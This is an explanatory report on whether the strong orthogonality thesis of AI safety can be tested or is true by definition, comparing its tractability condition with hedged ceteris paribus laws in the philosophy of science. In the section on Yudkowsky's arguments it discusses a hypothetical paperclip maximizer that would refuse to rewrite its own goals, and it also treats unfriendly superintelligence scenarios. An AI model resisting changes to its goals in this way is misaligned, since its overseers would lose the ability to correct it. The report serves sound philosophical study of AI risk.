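# Can the Strong Orthogonality Thesis Be Tested? Hedged Claims, Tractable Goals and Evidence

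## The strong orthogonality thesis and its tractability condition

The orthogonality thesis is a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence that an agent's intelligence and its ultimate goals can vary independently. If the thesis is true, a mind far more capable than any human could devote itself to human welfare or to making paperclips, and its intelligence would not rule out either goal. The name comes from geometry, where a point can move along one of two orthogonal, or perpendicular, axes without moving along the other.

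Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its standard wording. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguished a weak form, which concerns what is possible, from a strong form, which concerns difficulty. The strong form holds that creating an intelligent agent that pursues a goal is no harder than achieving the goal. Under its tractability condition, difficulty that already lies in the goal does not count against the strong form. Critics suspect that this exemption makes the thesis true by definition.

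The thesis matters to people who work on AI safety because, as Yudkowsky explains, two practical conclusions depend on it. The first is that people could build a nice AI. The second is that they could also try and fail, and the resulting AI would not decide to be nice on its own.

### Bostrom's version and its hedges

A terminal goal, which Bostrom calls a "final goal", is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a person who learns carpentry because she needs a table and a neighbour who learns it because he enjoys the work.

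Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, whether or not the agent's ends are sensible. His example, taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care at all about pains that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan flawlessly and so be intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

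Bostrom's thesis is that an agent could "in principle" have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is, and he qualifies both the goals and the levels of intelligence with the words "more or less". "In principle" means that the combination is logically possible. Bostrom adds in a note that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A system with very little intelligence may lack the memory to hold a very complex motivation. An agent may also need processing power to connect a motivation with its decision-making, without which it may not really "have" that motivation. Finally, an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid, and can modify itself, may not stay intelligent for long.

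Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong is blunter in *General Purpose Intelligence*, where he writes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient. He also excludes goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or one that the agent needs twenty years to consult. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with "more or less" any of the remaining goals. That claim is still hedged, but readers can at least tell in advance what sort of goal the two exclusions remove.

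### The weak form and the strong form

In its weak form, the thesis is that for every tractable goal there is a possible agent that pursues it. Yudkowsky reasons that since making paperclips is a tractable goal, some possible agent optimizes for paperclips. The agent only has to be possible, so it may be enormous, slow or damaged.

The claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently in theory demands little, as Armstrong's example of AIXI shows. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximizes whatever reward signal it is given. Nobody can build it, because no computer can carry out the calculation, and its computable relatives need impractically large amounts of computing power. AIXI is still quite good evidence for the theoretical claim, but it gives no reason to think that an agent of practical size could have any goal as easily as any other.

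In the strong form of the thesis, Yudkowsky claims that an agent pursuing a goal need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient" or have "weird defects of reflectivity". He summarizes this as "the agent is as tractable as the goal".

Reflectivity here means an agent's ability to think about its own aims and reasoning. Suppose any sufficiently intelligent mind that examined the goal of making paperclips would find it pointless and give it up. A paperclip maker that intelligent could then keep its goal only if it were built unable to examine its own aims, and that inability would probably make it worse at other kinds of thinking too. The weak form would then be true, because such an agent could exist, but the strong form would be false.

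A little notation makes the claim more exact. Let *U* be a function that scores outcomes, for example by counting paperclips, and let a policy π be a complete way of acting. An agent that steers by *U* has to answer two questions:

- What score should I expect if I follow a given policy, that is, what is E[*U* | π]?
- How can I find a policy for which that number is high?

The strong form is the claim that such an agent's thinking need be no harder than answering these two questions. Both are questions of fact that someone with no interest in paperclips could work on, which is why Yudkowsky compares an agent that wants paperclips with one that makes them for pay.

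Yudkowsky argues that such a single-minded agent could be good at science without curiosity, because it only needs to see, as well as we do, that research now will mean more paperclips later. A critic who predicts that the agent will neglect electromagnetism is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the agent does. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes a related point about drivers, nearly all of whom stop for fuel wherever they are going. Yudkowsky's argument seems right for an agent that already plans very well, but it is less obviously right for a mind of modest ability, for which curiosity might be an easy way to reach discoveries whose use nobody could have foreseen.

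"No added difficulty" can be read more or less strictly. In the comments under Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky suggested that the thesis is true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about equal in technology. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, had assumed a stricter standard, on which efficiency approaches 100% as the system becomes more sophisticated. He also thought that 99% confidence in the thesis was too high even if the standard were lowered to 50% efficiency. *If Anyone Builds It* makes a looser claim than either, that pursuing a goal for its own sake is "almost never that much harder" than pursuing it for instrumental reasons. A permanent overhead of 3% would refute the thesis on Christiano's reading but not on the other two.

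### Tractability, with three goals

Computer scientists call a problem tractable when a computation of realistic size can solve it. Similarly, a goal is tractable when an agent with realistic resources can work out actions that achieve it to a high degree. Yudkowsky explains the idea with three goals.

Making paperclips is tractable. People with a strong enough motive would have no special intellectual trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would still remember to grow and eat food in the meantime.

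His example of an intractable goal is to make the SHA-512 hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. SHA-512 is a standard function that turns any data into a string of 512 bits that looks random. No publicly known method for hitting a chosen output does meaningfully better than trial and error, and each trial has about one chance in 2^512 of success, or one in 10^154. The input would be a digitized description of the state of the whole universe, which no agent could read off, let alone adjust. The goal makes sense because some states would satisfy it, but nobody knows how to steer towards them.

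The last goal is to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. That is contradictory, so no agent could achieve it, however much computing power it had.

The apple example shows why the thesis needs a tractability condition. If the thesis required a successful agent for every goal, a single impossible goal would make it false, for reasons that have nothing to do with minds.

An agent can still *have* an impossible goal, as Armstrong points out in a footnote. His example is disproving modus ponens (the rule that takes us from "A" and "if A then B" to "B") within classical logic. An intelligent agent would soon realize that this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. So if "pursues a goal" only meant "tries to achieve it", the apples would not be a counterexample and the thesis would not need the condition. But the claim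 people care about is that an agent with a strange goal could be good at achieving it, and that claim has to allow for how hard the goal is.

The two forms make that allowance differently. The weak form covers only tractable goals. The strong form allows for degrees of tractability (making a thousand paperclips is easier than making a galaxy of them) by comparing the difficulty of having an agent that pursues a goal with the difficulty of the goal itself, whatever that is. The comparison depends on which difficulties belong to the goal and which to the agent, and Yudkowsky has a separate rule for that.

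The thesis covers goals about results in the world, so he also excludes goals that dictate how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips.

### What the thesis leaves open

The thesis does not imply that all goals are equally likely. *If Anyone Builds It* says explicitly that any given way of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. Many people miss this because they read "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated". *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a poll in which 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or an extremely weak one. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and the post notes that a comment probably influenced the second poll,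 so the results show only that the confusion exists.

Some recent criticism is mainly about which agents are likely to arise. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, grants that a brilliant paperclip maximizer exists somewhere among possible minds, but argues that competition would favour agents that value intelligence itself. That claim is compatible with the strong form as Yudkowsky states it. The post also argues that an agent must use computation to keep the concept of a paperclip coherent as its picture of physics changes, and this does bear on the strong form. It would be a problem for the thesis if the extra computation came from wanting paperclips, but not if anyone who set out to make them would need it too.

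The thesis also allows for designs that suit only some goals, since Yudkowsky claims that for each goal there is at least one possible agent that pursues it. His example of a limited design is AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI, which can only pursue direct functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would not be easy to rework it into an agent that pursues the goal of creating huge diamonds in the world.

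The thesis also does not settle which morality is true, or whether any is. It does conflict with the view that anyone who understands what is right must be moved by it. Yudkowsky calls this view "universalist moral internalism" and thinks that most philosophers who call themselves internalists hold something milder. Bostrom suggests that his version of the thesis could hold even if moral facts motivate whoever fully grasps them, because an agent might reason perfectly about means but lack some faculty needed to grasp those facts. This defense is safer for the weak form than for the strong one. If the missing faculty were useful for anything else, the agent would have the sort of defect that the strong form rules out.

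### Analytic, empirical, falsifiable

The suspicion that the thesis is true by definition runs together several questions that have different answers.

A sentence is analytic if it is true because of what its words mean, whatever the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives the example "Pediatricians are doctors", which anyone who understands the words can see is true. A sentence is empirical if its truth depends on how the world is. "Pediatricians are rich" is empirical because its truth depends on how pediatricians are doing. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine doubted that the line between analytic sentences and the rest is real, and borderline cases are certainly hard to place, but the clear cases are enough for this report.

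A sentence is falsifiable, an idea that comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, if some possible observation is incompatible with it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a single black swan would refute it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* contrasts that example with "Unicorns exist". This sentence isn't analytic, but nobody can definitively show that it is false, because failing to find a unicorn in one place doesn't rule out unicorns elsewhere.

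| Sentence | Analytic? | Falsifiable? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pediatricians are doctors | Yes | No | Yes |
| All swans are white | No | Yes | No |
| Unicorns exist | No | No | Almost certainly not |
| Nobody has ever run a mile in under three minutes | No | Yes | Yes |

Even if the orthogonality thesis were unfalsifiable, it would not have to be analytic. It might be more like the sentence about unicorns. The weak form is somewhat like that sentence, since it claims that for each tractable goal, a suitable agent exists somewhere among all possible designs. If engineers tried for decades to build an agent with some goal and failed, a defender could always answer that they had looked in the wrong place. And if the thesis were falsifiable, that would not count against its truth, as the example of the runners shows.

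Mathematicians don't need experiments to establish that two times two is four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that many philosophers hoped to show that all of mathematics is analytic. Kant thought that even 7 + 5 = 12 was not. Whether or not mathematics is analytic, a mathematical claim can be very hard to establish and can surprise the people who prove it. A claim about every possible design for a mind looks partly mathematical, so a proof might refute it where no observation could.

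Yudkowsky means the thesis to be "empirically-true-in-practice", and Armstrong calls the question he addresses "mainly empirical". Whether the strong form could turn out false depends on how one specifies its tractability condition.

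## The charge that the thesis is true by definition

Suppose researchers found that every capable agent with the goal of making paperclips has to spend a tenth of its computing power preserving that goal. This would look like evidence against the strong form of the thesis. But a defender could reply that making paperclips is less tractable than people had thought, and that the thesis already allows for hard goals. If the researchers then found another burden on such agents, the defender could give the same reply.

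People who say that the thesis is true by definition suspect that this reply is always available. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A defender can redescribe any difficulty in having an agent with goal *U* as a difficulty of *U* itself.
2. The tractability condition exempts difficulties of *U*.
3. So no difficulty can count against the thesis.

The conclusion follows, and the premise about exemption only restates the tractability condition. The premise in dispute is the one about redescription.

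Let *A*(*U*) be the resources that an agent needs to reach a given result, say a million paperclips, when *U* is its terminal goal. Let *T*(*U*) be the difficulty of the goal, in the same units. The strong form is then the claim that, for every goal *U*,

*A*(*U*) = *T*(*U*).

Whether the thesis could be false depends on how one measures *T*(*U*). Suppose a measure that ignores who wants the paperclips gives 100 units, while the agent that wants them needs 130. The two sides of the equation then differ by 30, so the thesis is false. But suppose someone defines *T*(*U*) as whatever the agent with goal *U* turns out to need. Then *T*(*U*) is also 130, and the equation becomes *A*(*U*) = *A*(*U*), which would still hold if the agent needed 13,000 units. On that definition the thesis is analytic, and nobody could learn anything about minds from it.

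A builder could use the same trick by promising that a house will cost no more than its materials and then counting every overrun, including his wages, as "materials". His customer can hold him to the promise only if they agreed beforehand on what counts as a material.

Hardly anyone would propose such a definition openly, and Yudkowsky denies that he means the thesis to be true by definition. *What is the orthogonality thesis?*, an online explainer, quotes a short version of his strong form, "preferences are no harder to embody than to calculate". Embodying a preference and calculating how to satisfy it sound like different tasks, so one could turn out harder. Defenders might still erase the difference by accident as they respond to awkward cases one by one.

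In a comment on Arbital's article, Christiano complained that it argued for the thesis without describing any plausible way the thesis could be false. The article's current text does describe one, in which a paperclip maker keeps its goal only because it can't examine its own aims. Christiano suggested others. In one, some of a powerful agent's many internal processes become good at multiplying instead of serving the agent's overall goal, and the agent must work constantly to restrain them. An agent that only wanted to spread its influence might save some of that effort by letting its character drift. It would then have a lasting advantage over an agent that wanted paperclips.

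If Christiano's scenario came true, anyone who had settled in advance what belongs to the goal of making paperclips would have to count it as a refutation. A defender could still save the thesis by saying that every goal except spreading one's influence is a little less tractable than it looks. That would be a strange thing to say about paperclips, because the effort in the scenario goes into keeping the agent loyal to its goal, and none of it helps anyone work out how to make them.

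### Which goals count

A definition can also protect the thesis by limiting the goals it covers. In *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a comment on Arbital, Geraschenko (2016) worried that people defend the thesis in a "true-but-useless" form and then rely on a "useful-but-implausible" form without noticing the switch.

One of Geraschenko's examples is circular preferences. An agent has them if it prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. If it starts with juice, it will pay a little to swap the juice for coffee, then the coffee for tea, then the tea for juice, and it ends up poorer with the drink it started with. Proponents of the thesis had told him that no arbitrarily powerful agent has circular preferences, but that this isn't a counterexample because "goal space" excludes them. He wanted to know what else goal space excludes.

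If goal space contains every goal that our current understanding of intelligence doesn't rule out, he thought, the thesis is probably false, because a better understanding would very likely rule out more. An agent that grasped certain symmetries, for example, might be unable to keep some goals. But if goal space contains only the goals that powerful agents can have, the thesis is a tautology. The thesis is that every goal in *G*, the set of goals it covers, is also in *H*, the set of goals that some powerful agent could have. Defining *G* as *H* reduces this to the claim that everything in *H* is in *H*, which is the *x* = *x* problem again.

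Yudkowsky replied that circular preferences hardly matter, because every argument he knew of that depends on the thesis still works if the thesis covers only agents without them. A friendly AI should still be possible, and so should a paperclip maximizer. That seems right, and there is another reason to think the exclusion is legitimate, which doesn't depend on any facts about powerful minds. The strong form is about goals that some function *U* can score, and no function can score circular preferences. It would have to make *U*(tea) greater than *U*(coffee), *U*(coffee) greater than *U*(juice), and *U*(juice) greater than *U*(tea), which would make *U*(tea) greater than itself.

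Geraschenko's point about symmetry is harder to answer. Parfit describes a man who doesn't care about pains that fall on a Tuesday, and a function can score his preferences. Suppose no very capable agent could keep such a preference, because any mind with an accurate picture of time would find Tuesdays too much like other days. This would be a counterexample to the thesis. A defender who then removed the Tuesday preference from goal space because powerful minds don't have it would be defining *G* as *H*.

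Geraschenko also asked about an agent that wants to maximize phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. If such an agent is impossible, he wondered why a paperclip maximizer would be any different, since it might change what it counts as a paperclip once it learned that static electricity can hold papers together. Yudkowsky thought that the two cases have the same answer. Phlogiston is an easy case for tractability, because nobody could make any. An agent whose idea of a paperclip kept shifting would be a more serious problem, because paperclips exist and people who wanted to sell them could easily make more.

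Yudkowsky's first argument for the thesis is that if describing a mind takes a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so a claim that *some* mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. Geraschenko compared this to claiming that some integer has two different prime factorizations "because there are so many integers". It is a theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way (60 is only 2 × 2 × 3 × 5), so searching infinitely many of them won't turn up an exception. He thought there were probably theorems showing that enough cognitive power restricts an agent's goals.

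Yudkowsky agreed that the argument from numbers proves too much on its own, since it would support circular preferences equally well. He thought it was useful for getting people to stop asking what "AI" will want, as though AIs were a single new species. He also pointed out that it was only the first of six progressively stronger arguments on his list. In the third, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would foresee the killings. Similarly, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximizer would refuse to rewrite itself to want something else, because it would foresee fewer paperclips.

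Geraschenko has the stronger argument about Gandhi. As he said later in the thread under Arbital's article, the example suggests that agents will try to preserve their goals, but not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. An agent with circular preferences might also defend them against every change, and might stay weak as a result. His charge of tautology is less convincing, because his comparison with integers counts against it. A theorem that great intelligence excludes certain goals would refute the thesis, but no theorem can refute a tautology. Anyone who thinks such a theorem could exist is therefore reading the thesis as a claim with some content.

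He also objected that Yudkowsky's argument about tractable search seemed to concern how hard it is to *accomplish* different goals, when the question is how hard it is to *hold* them. He admitted that he didn't fully understand the argument, but the distinction is right, and it matters for the tractability condition. That condition exempts the difficulty of accomplishing *U*. If defenders also let it exempt the difficulty of holding *U*, they make the redescription premise true but the thesis empty.

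### Redescription in practice

Defenders do redescribe difficulties in this way. Jessica Taylor, who used to work on AI alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in an essay that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and goals that stay fixed. She brings up undecidable statements, which a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute. A commenter suggested that the tractability condition already covers them, because if the best way to pursue a goal depends on an undecidable statement, the goal is undecidable too.

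Taylor answered that she was attacking both strong orthogonality and the opposing thesis, which she calls diagonality, that final goals converge as intelligence increases. The commenter had defended strong orthogonality against her point about undecidable statements, but that point was part of her case against diagonality. The commenter then conceded having misread what she was arguing for there.

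The redescription was fair, though, because if no one can settle the statement, a person who makes paperclips only for the money gets stuck at the same point as an agent that loves paperclips. As the commenter also noted, people can gather evidence short of proof about such statements, and that evidence would help both equally.

A LessWrong post, *beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, drew a similar response. The post argues that an agent can only have goals that its picture of the world can express. A worm with 302 neurons can try to avoid heat and cold, but it has no concept of a job, so it can't want one. The post adds that every agent is smaller than its world and has to simplify it, so some concepts will be too large even for a superintelligence. It concludes that this "kills the orthogonality thesis stone-dead". A commenter replied that it was fair to count "conceptual complexity" as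 part of computational tractability, and that the post had therefore attacked a more naive version of the thesis.

The commenter seems right about the worm, since no wage would get it to find a job either. The claim about superintelligence is less clear. An agent that works for pay might get by with a rough version of a very large concept by asking its employer about doubtful cases, which an agent that has the goal as its own couldn't do. If wanting something takes a fuller understanding of it than supplying it to someone else does, the difference is a difficulty of having the goal, and calling it "conceptual complexity" would hide that.

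There might be ways around this. Christiano mentioned that an agent could hold a complicated goal indirectly, by wanting whatever is written in a certain envelope, which it could consult. But he thought that even an indirect goal might make the agent slightly less efficient if it took more space to represent than the simplest direct goals.

The redescription premise is true if it is only about what people can say, because anyone can call anything a difficulty of the goal. The charge needs the stronger claim that the new description is always correct. That description seems correct for undecidable statements and for the worm, doubtful for concepts that an employee could leave vague, and wrong for Christiano's unruly internal processes. A rule for sorting such cases needs a measure of the goal's difficulty that doesn't mention the agent that has the goal.

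### What people mean by "trivial"

Critics more often call the thesis "trivial" than "analytic", and they can mean quite different things by it:

- It is true because of what words like "goal", "intelligence" and "tractable" mean.
- It tells us something about the world, but something obvious.
- It is no practical use to anyone, even if it is true.

A claim can be obvious, analytic or useless without being the other two. It is obvious that people need water, but the meanings of the words don't make it true. A long theorem of logic may be analytic and still surprise people. The exact number of pebbles on a beach is neither obvious nor a matter of definition, but hardly anyone has a use for it.

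Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, is the best-known source of this complaint. *What is the orthogonality thesis?* reports that she considers the thesis trivial, false or unintelligible, depending on its interpretation. In a LessWrong discussion she charged that the thesis is analytic, explaining that it is trivially true only under bad definitions of "intelligence" and "goal". But she also complained about its practical use, saying the claim is so weak that Bostrom would have had little need to raise it except to slide from what is possible to what is probable.

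One participant in the discussion answered that the right word was "obvious". In their view, a superintelligence could plainly pursue arbitrary goals, and Yudkowsky's strong form is fairly obvious too, at least for goals that aren't massively complex. But some people deny the thesis, so it is still worth stating.

Some people deny the thesis, or at least doubt it. *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts its probability near 50%. The post argues that if some things are objectively worth pursuing, a smart enough mind would realize which ones. If it were also really rational, it would pursue them, giving up paperclips for something like pleasure.

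Doubters like this show that the thesis isn't obvious to everyone. They are only weak evidence that it isn't true by definition, because they may be using the key words differently. In that post, "rational" seems to include caring about the right things, while Bostrom's "intelligence" does not.

Opponents of the thesis can also win by definition. If only minds with reasonable aims count as intelligent, no paperclip maximizer is intelligent, and the thesis is false however capable such an agent may be. Arbital likens this to the "No True Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone claims that no Scotsman does a certain thing and dismisses any who does as not a true Scotsman. Yudkowsky answers that a paperclip maximizer able to build Dyson spheres (structures around stars that would capture their energy) has the same power whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. This is a good answer, and it also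 counts against careless defenders of the thesis, because calling an obstacle "a difficulty of the goal" doesn't make it any smaller for the agent that faces it.

A different reply to Belrose is that the thesis has practical use. Another LessWrong post pointed out that it had undone an early argument of Yudkowsky's. He had once reasoned that people should build a superintelligence because almost any ultimate goal would be easier to reach with one, and because it could work out the meaning of life and achieve it. But the argument doesn't rule out "the meaning of life" being paperclips, or whatever else the AI ended up wanting. People who accept that an AI could want such things will no longer see the argument as a reason to build one.

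Commenters objected that one could reject Yudkowsky's early argument on other grounds, that the thesis gives no probabilities, and that it might equally encourage someone to go ahead, since an AI that can have any goal can have a good one. These objections seem correct, but they only show that the thesis can't be used to estimate how large the risk is. It still removes one false guarantee that at least one person had relied on.

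These replies, however good, don't answer the charge that the thesis is analytic. Analytic truths can correct mistakes, as when someone looks for the largest whole number and a friend explains why there can't be one. So a defender can show that the thesis is useful, and that people doubt it, without showing that it could have been false.

Belrose doesn't seem to think the strong form is true by definition. She called it pretty obviously false, because knowledge and skills aren't neutral between goals, and because the right training data is much scarcer for some goals than for others. The participant who had called the thesis obvious agreed that current methods make some goals harder to pursue competently, but took the strong form to be about whether an AI tries to pursue a goal at all. That reading concedes too much, because if the strong form doesn't cover how well the agent pursues its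 goal, it no longer rules out the twisted and inefficient agents that were supposed to separate it from the weak form.

The wording of the strong form has also changed, which makes Belrose's objection easier to dismiss. An earlier version said there is no extra difficulty in "creating" an agent to pursue a goal, while the current one says there is none in the "existence" of such an agent. A shortage of training data makes an agent harder to create, but it needn't make the finished agent any worse. Someone who cares about what engineers can build will want the earlier version. Pointing out that the goal is tractable doesn't answer Belrose's objection to that version, because a goal can be easy to achieve and still be hard to train into an AI.

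### From possible to likely

Belrose's remark about sliding from the possible to the probable is a common criticism. Critics say that people defend the claim that an intelligent agent *could* have almost any goal, then rely on a claim about which goals it *will* have. Philosophers call this a "motte and bailey" argument, after a type of castle whose residents live in a pleasant courtyard, the bailey, and retreat to a strong tower, the motte, when attacked.

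The fullest version of this charge is in the Effective Altruism Forum post whose polls were discussed earlier. In its account, the easily defended claim is that almost any motivation could in theory go with high intelligence. A stronger claim is that there is a substantial chance of an unfriendly AI. The post calls this plausible but says it needs its own evidence. The strongest claim is that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship. On that view, an AI's goals are like a random draw from an enormous range, of which only a sliver is compatible with human life, so an unfriendly AI is almost certain.

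The post's first poll is poor evidence that people confuse these claims. It was small, and someone pointed out that respondents might have taken "no relationship" to mean only that intelligence doesn't strictly imply any particular goal, which is the claim about possibility. The post's estimate that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis misread it as a claim of independence is little more than a guess.

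Published wording is better evidence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney describes the thesis as roughly the claim that there is "no intrinsic relationship" between intelligence and final goals. He then explains that intelligence "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goals. These are different claims, since dark clouds don't guarantee rain but are related to it. The loose wording doesn't harm his argument, because he concludes only that people shouldn't be *extremely* confident that an AI will lack a tendency that agents with most possible goals would share.

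Critics also blur the line between what is possible and what is likely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The paper rejects this separation because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve living things, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Yet the paper presents the thesis as a claim about what an agent could pursue "in theory". How minds evolved on Earth may be evidence about which minds are likely, at least if AI developers follow a similar path, but it doesn't show that other kinds are impossible.

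It is less clear that the best-known proponents make the mistake. Belrose finds it in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but the passage that a defender quoted in reply includes another premise. Bostrom writes there that the thesis should stop people from "blithely" assuming that a superintelligence will share human values. He adds that it would be technically much easier to build one that only wants to calculate the digits of pi, and concludes that without special effort the first superintelligence may have some such goal. His conclusion about likelihood depends on the claim that simple goals are easier to build in. Even Bostrom's defender thought that claim was wrong, but it is not true by definition.

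*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes a similar charge against the paperclip maximizer example. The post accepts the example as an illustration that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values, but objects when writers then assume, without argument, that such a crude goal would survive while the mind that has it keeps reflecting on itself and improving. That assumption is plainly empirical, and the post says its author would have to reconsider if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world.

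Most of this criticism does not address the strong form, which is a claim about the resources an agent needs to run. Even if an agent that wants paperclips needs no more resources than any other, it may be very rare, because nobody may ever want to build one. If it needs many more, it is still possible, but rivals would tend to outcompete it. Evidence about resource needs therefore helps show how likely such agents are, but does not settle the question. A defender who responds to evidence of extra resource needs by saying that such an agent could still exist has given up the strong form and is defending the weak one.

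## Hedged laws in the philosophy of science: false or empty

When demand for a product rises and the supply stays the same, its price goes up. This law has exceptions. Sellers may not notice the extra demand, buyers may behave irrationally, or an earthquake may close the market. Economists say that such laws hold *ceteris paribus*, Latin for "other things being equal", which often means "unless something interferes". Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether a law with that clause has any content. The tractability condition raises much the same worry about the orthogonality thesis.

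Lange (1993), in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*, presents the worry as a dilemma in which a law is false without its hedge and empty with it. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, apply the dilemma to the law of demand. Let *D* be a rise in demand with supply unchanged, and *R* a rise in price. The plain law, "if *D*, then *R*", is very probably false, since prices sometimes fail to rise. Listing the exceptions doesn't help, because the list has no end. Adding "unless something interferes" removes them, but if "interferes" covers anything that stops the price from rising, the law amounts to "if *D*, then *R* or not *R*", which would be true even if prices fell every time demand rose.

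Lange's example is a metal bar that expands in proportion to its rise in temperature, unless someone is hammering on the end. Even this one exception is hard to state exactly, because if the hammering is gentle and the bar lies on a slippery surface, the bar will slide and expand as usual.

He thinks the law has content anyway, because physicists share an understanding of when to apply it. They know without being told that a hammered bar is not a counterexample. He contrasts them with a runner who claims she can run a four-minute mile but adds a new exception after each failure, such as "except on this track" or "except on sunny Tuesdays in March", so that nobody can tell what she has committed herself to.

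Earman and Roberts reply that agreement among experts is not enough, because a whole scientific community could quietly change what it counts as interference as awkward results came in. They think the only safeguard is to state what the law claims before testing it. This seems right, and the tractability condition does badly even by Lange's more lenient standard. Physicists agree about hammered bars, but people who discuss the orthogonality thesis do not agree about, for example, whether a concept's complexity is part of a goal's difficulty.

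### Hempel's provisos

Lange attributed his dilemma to Hempel's *Provisoes* (1988). A proviso, in Hempel's sense, is an unstated assumption that people need to get from a theory to a prediction about a particular case. If someone breaks a bar magnet in two and hangs the halves close together on long threads, the theory of magnetism leads us to expect that they will swing into line. A strong draught or another magnet nearby could prevent this, and the theory doesn't rule out draughts. Whoever makes the prediction therefore assumes that nothing else is acting on the two halves.

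Earman and Roberts argue that this is a different problem from Lange's. Suppose an astronomer uses Newton's laws to predict how two stars will orbit each other, assuming that their mutual gravity is the only force at work. If a magnetic force also acts on them, her prediction will fail, but Newton's second law, *f* = *ma*, will still hold, because *f* is the total force on a body, whatever produces it. The proviso is a condition for applying the law to these stars, and the law is meant to be true without it. The proviso can also be stated briefly, as the condition that the total force on each star equals the gravitational pull of the other. Lange's dilemma is about laws that are false unless hedged, and whose hedges nobody can spell out.

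A defender of the strong form would like it to resemble Newton's law. In the equation *A*(*U*) = *T*(*U*), *T*(*U*) is all of the goal's difficulty, so a very hard goal is not an exception to the equation, just as magnetism is not an exception to *f* = *ma*. But physicists can work out forces without observing the motion they cause. For example, they can calculate the gravitational force between two stars from their masses and the distance between them. If they instead defined the total force as whatever mass times acceleration turned out to be, *f* = *ma* would be true by definition. Likewise, *T*(*U*) has to be determined independently of *A*(*U*), or *A*(*U*) = *T*(*U*) will be true by definition.

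Hempel knew that scientists sometimes blame interference they can't identify. Robert Millikan measured the electric charges on tiny oil drops and concluded that every charge was a multiple of one smallest charge. Felix Ehrenhaft reported smaller charges. Millikan suggested that dust had settled on Ehrenhaft's drops, that the drops had partly evaporated, or that Ehrenhaft's battery was running down. Nobody fully established what had gone wrong, but other scientists generally could not reproduce Ehrenhaft's results, while Millikan's ideas held up in quite different applications.

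Still, Hempel warned that scientists can't make a general policy of blaming some unspecified proviso, because a theory defended that way could no longer predict or explain anything. Millikan could reasonably make a few vague excuses because his theory had made successful predictions elsewhere. The orthogonality thesis has no comparable record, so its defenders have less justification for such excuses.

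### Comparative and exclusive hedges

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) explains the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's distinction between two quite different uses of "other things being equal", as a comparative hedge and as an exclusive one.

With a comparative hedge, one factor varies while the others stay the same. "Other things being equal, drivers with more alcohol in their blood are more likely to have an accident" compares drivers who are otherwise alike. They may all be tired, as long as they are equally tired.

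An exclusive hedge requires interfering factors to be absent. For example, "other things being equal, planets move in ellipses" holds only if no sizeable force except the sun's gravity acts on the planet. A constant extra force would spoil the ellipse just as a changing one would. Many laws have both kinds of hedge. The law of demand compares markets with the same supply and also excludes price controls.

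A comparative hedge holds everything else constant except the effects of the factor being varied. Alcohol slows people's reactions, so a researcher who only compared drunk and sober drivers with equally quick reactions would miss one of the main ways in which alcohol causes accidents. Likewise, any computing power that an agent uses to preserve its goal is an effect of having the goal, so a fair comparison has to count it toward the computing power that the goal requires.

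Exclusive hedges can be definite or indefinite. A definite hedge names what it excludes. If physicists say that a heated bar expands in proportion to its rise in temperature "provided no outside stress acts on it", their claim is complete. Earman and Roberts call it "lazy" to write "other things being equal" in such a case, since the writer could have stated the condition. The hedge in "Other things being equal, birds can fly" is indefinite, because a bird may have a broken wing or oil on its feathers, and no finite list would cover every such exception. Lange's dilemma is a problem for indefinite hedges, because a claim with a definite hedge is specific enough to be wrong.

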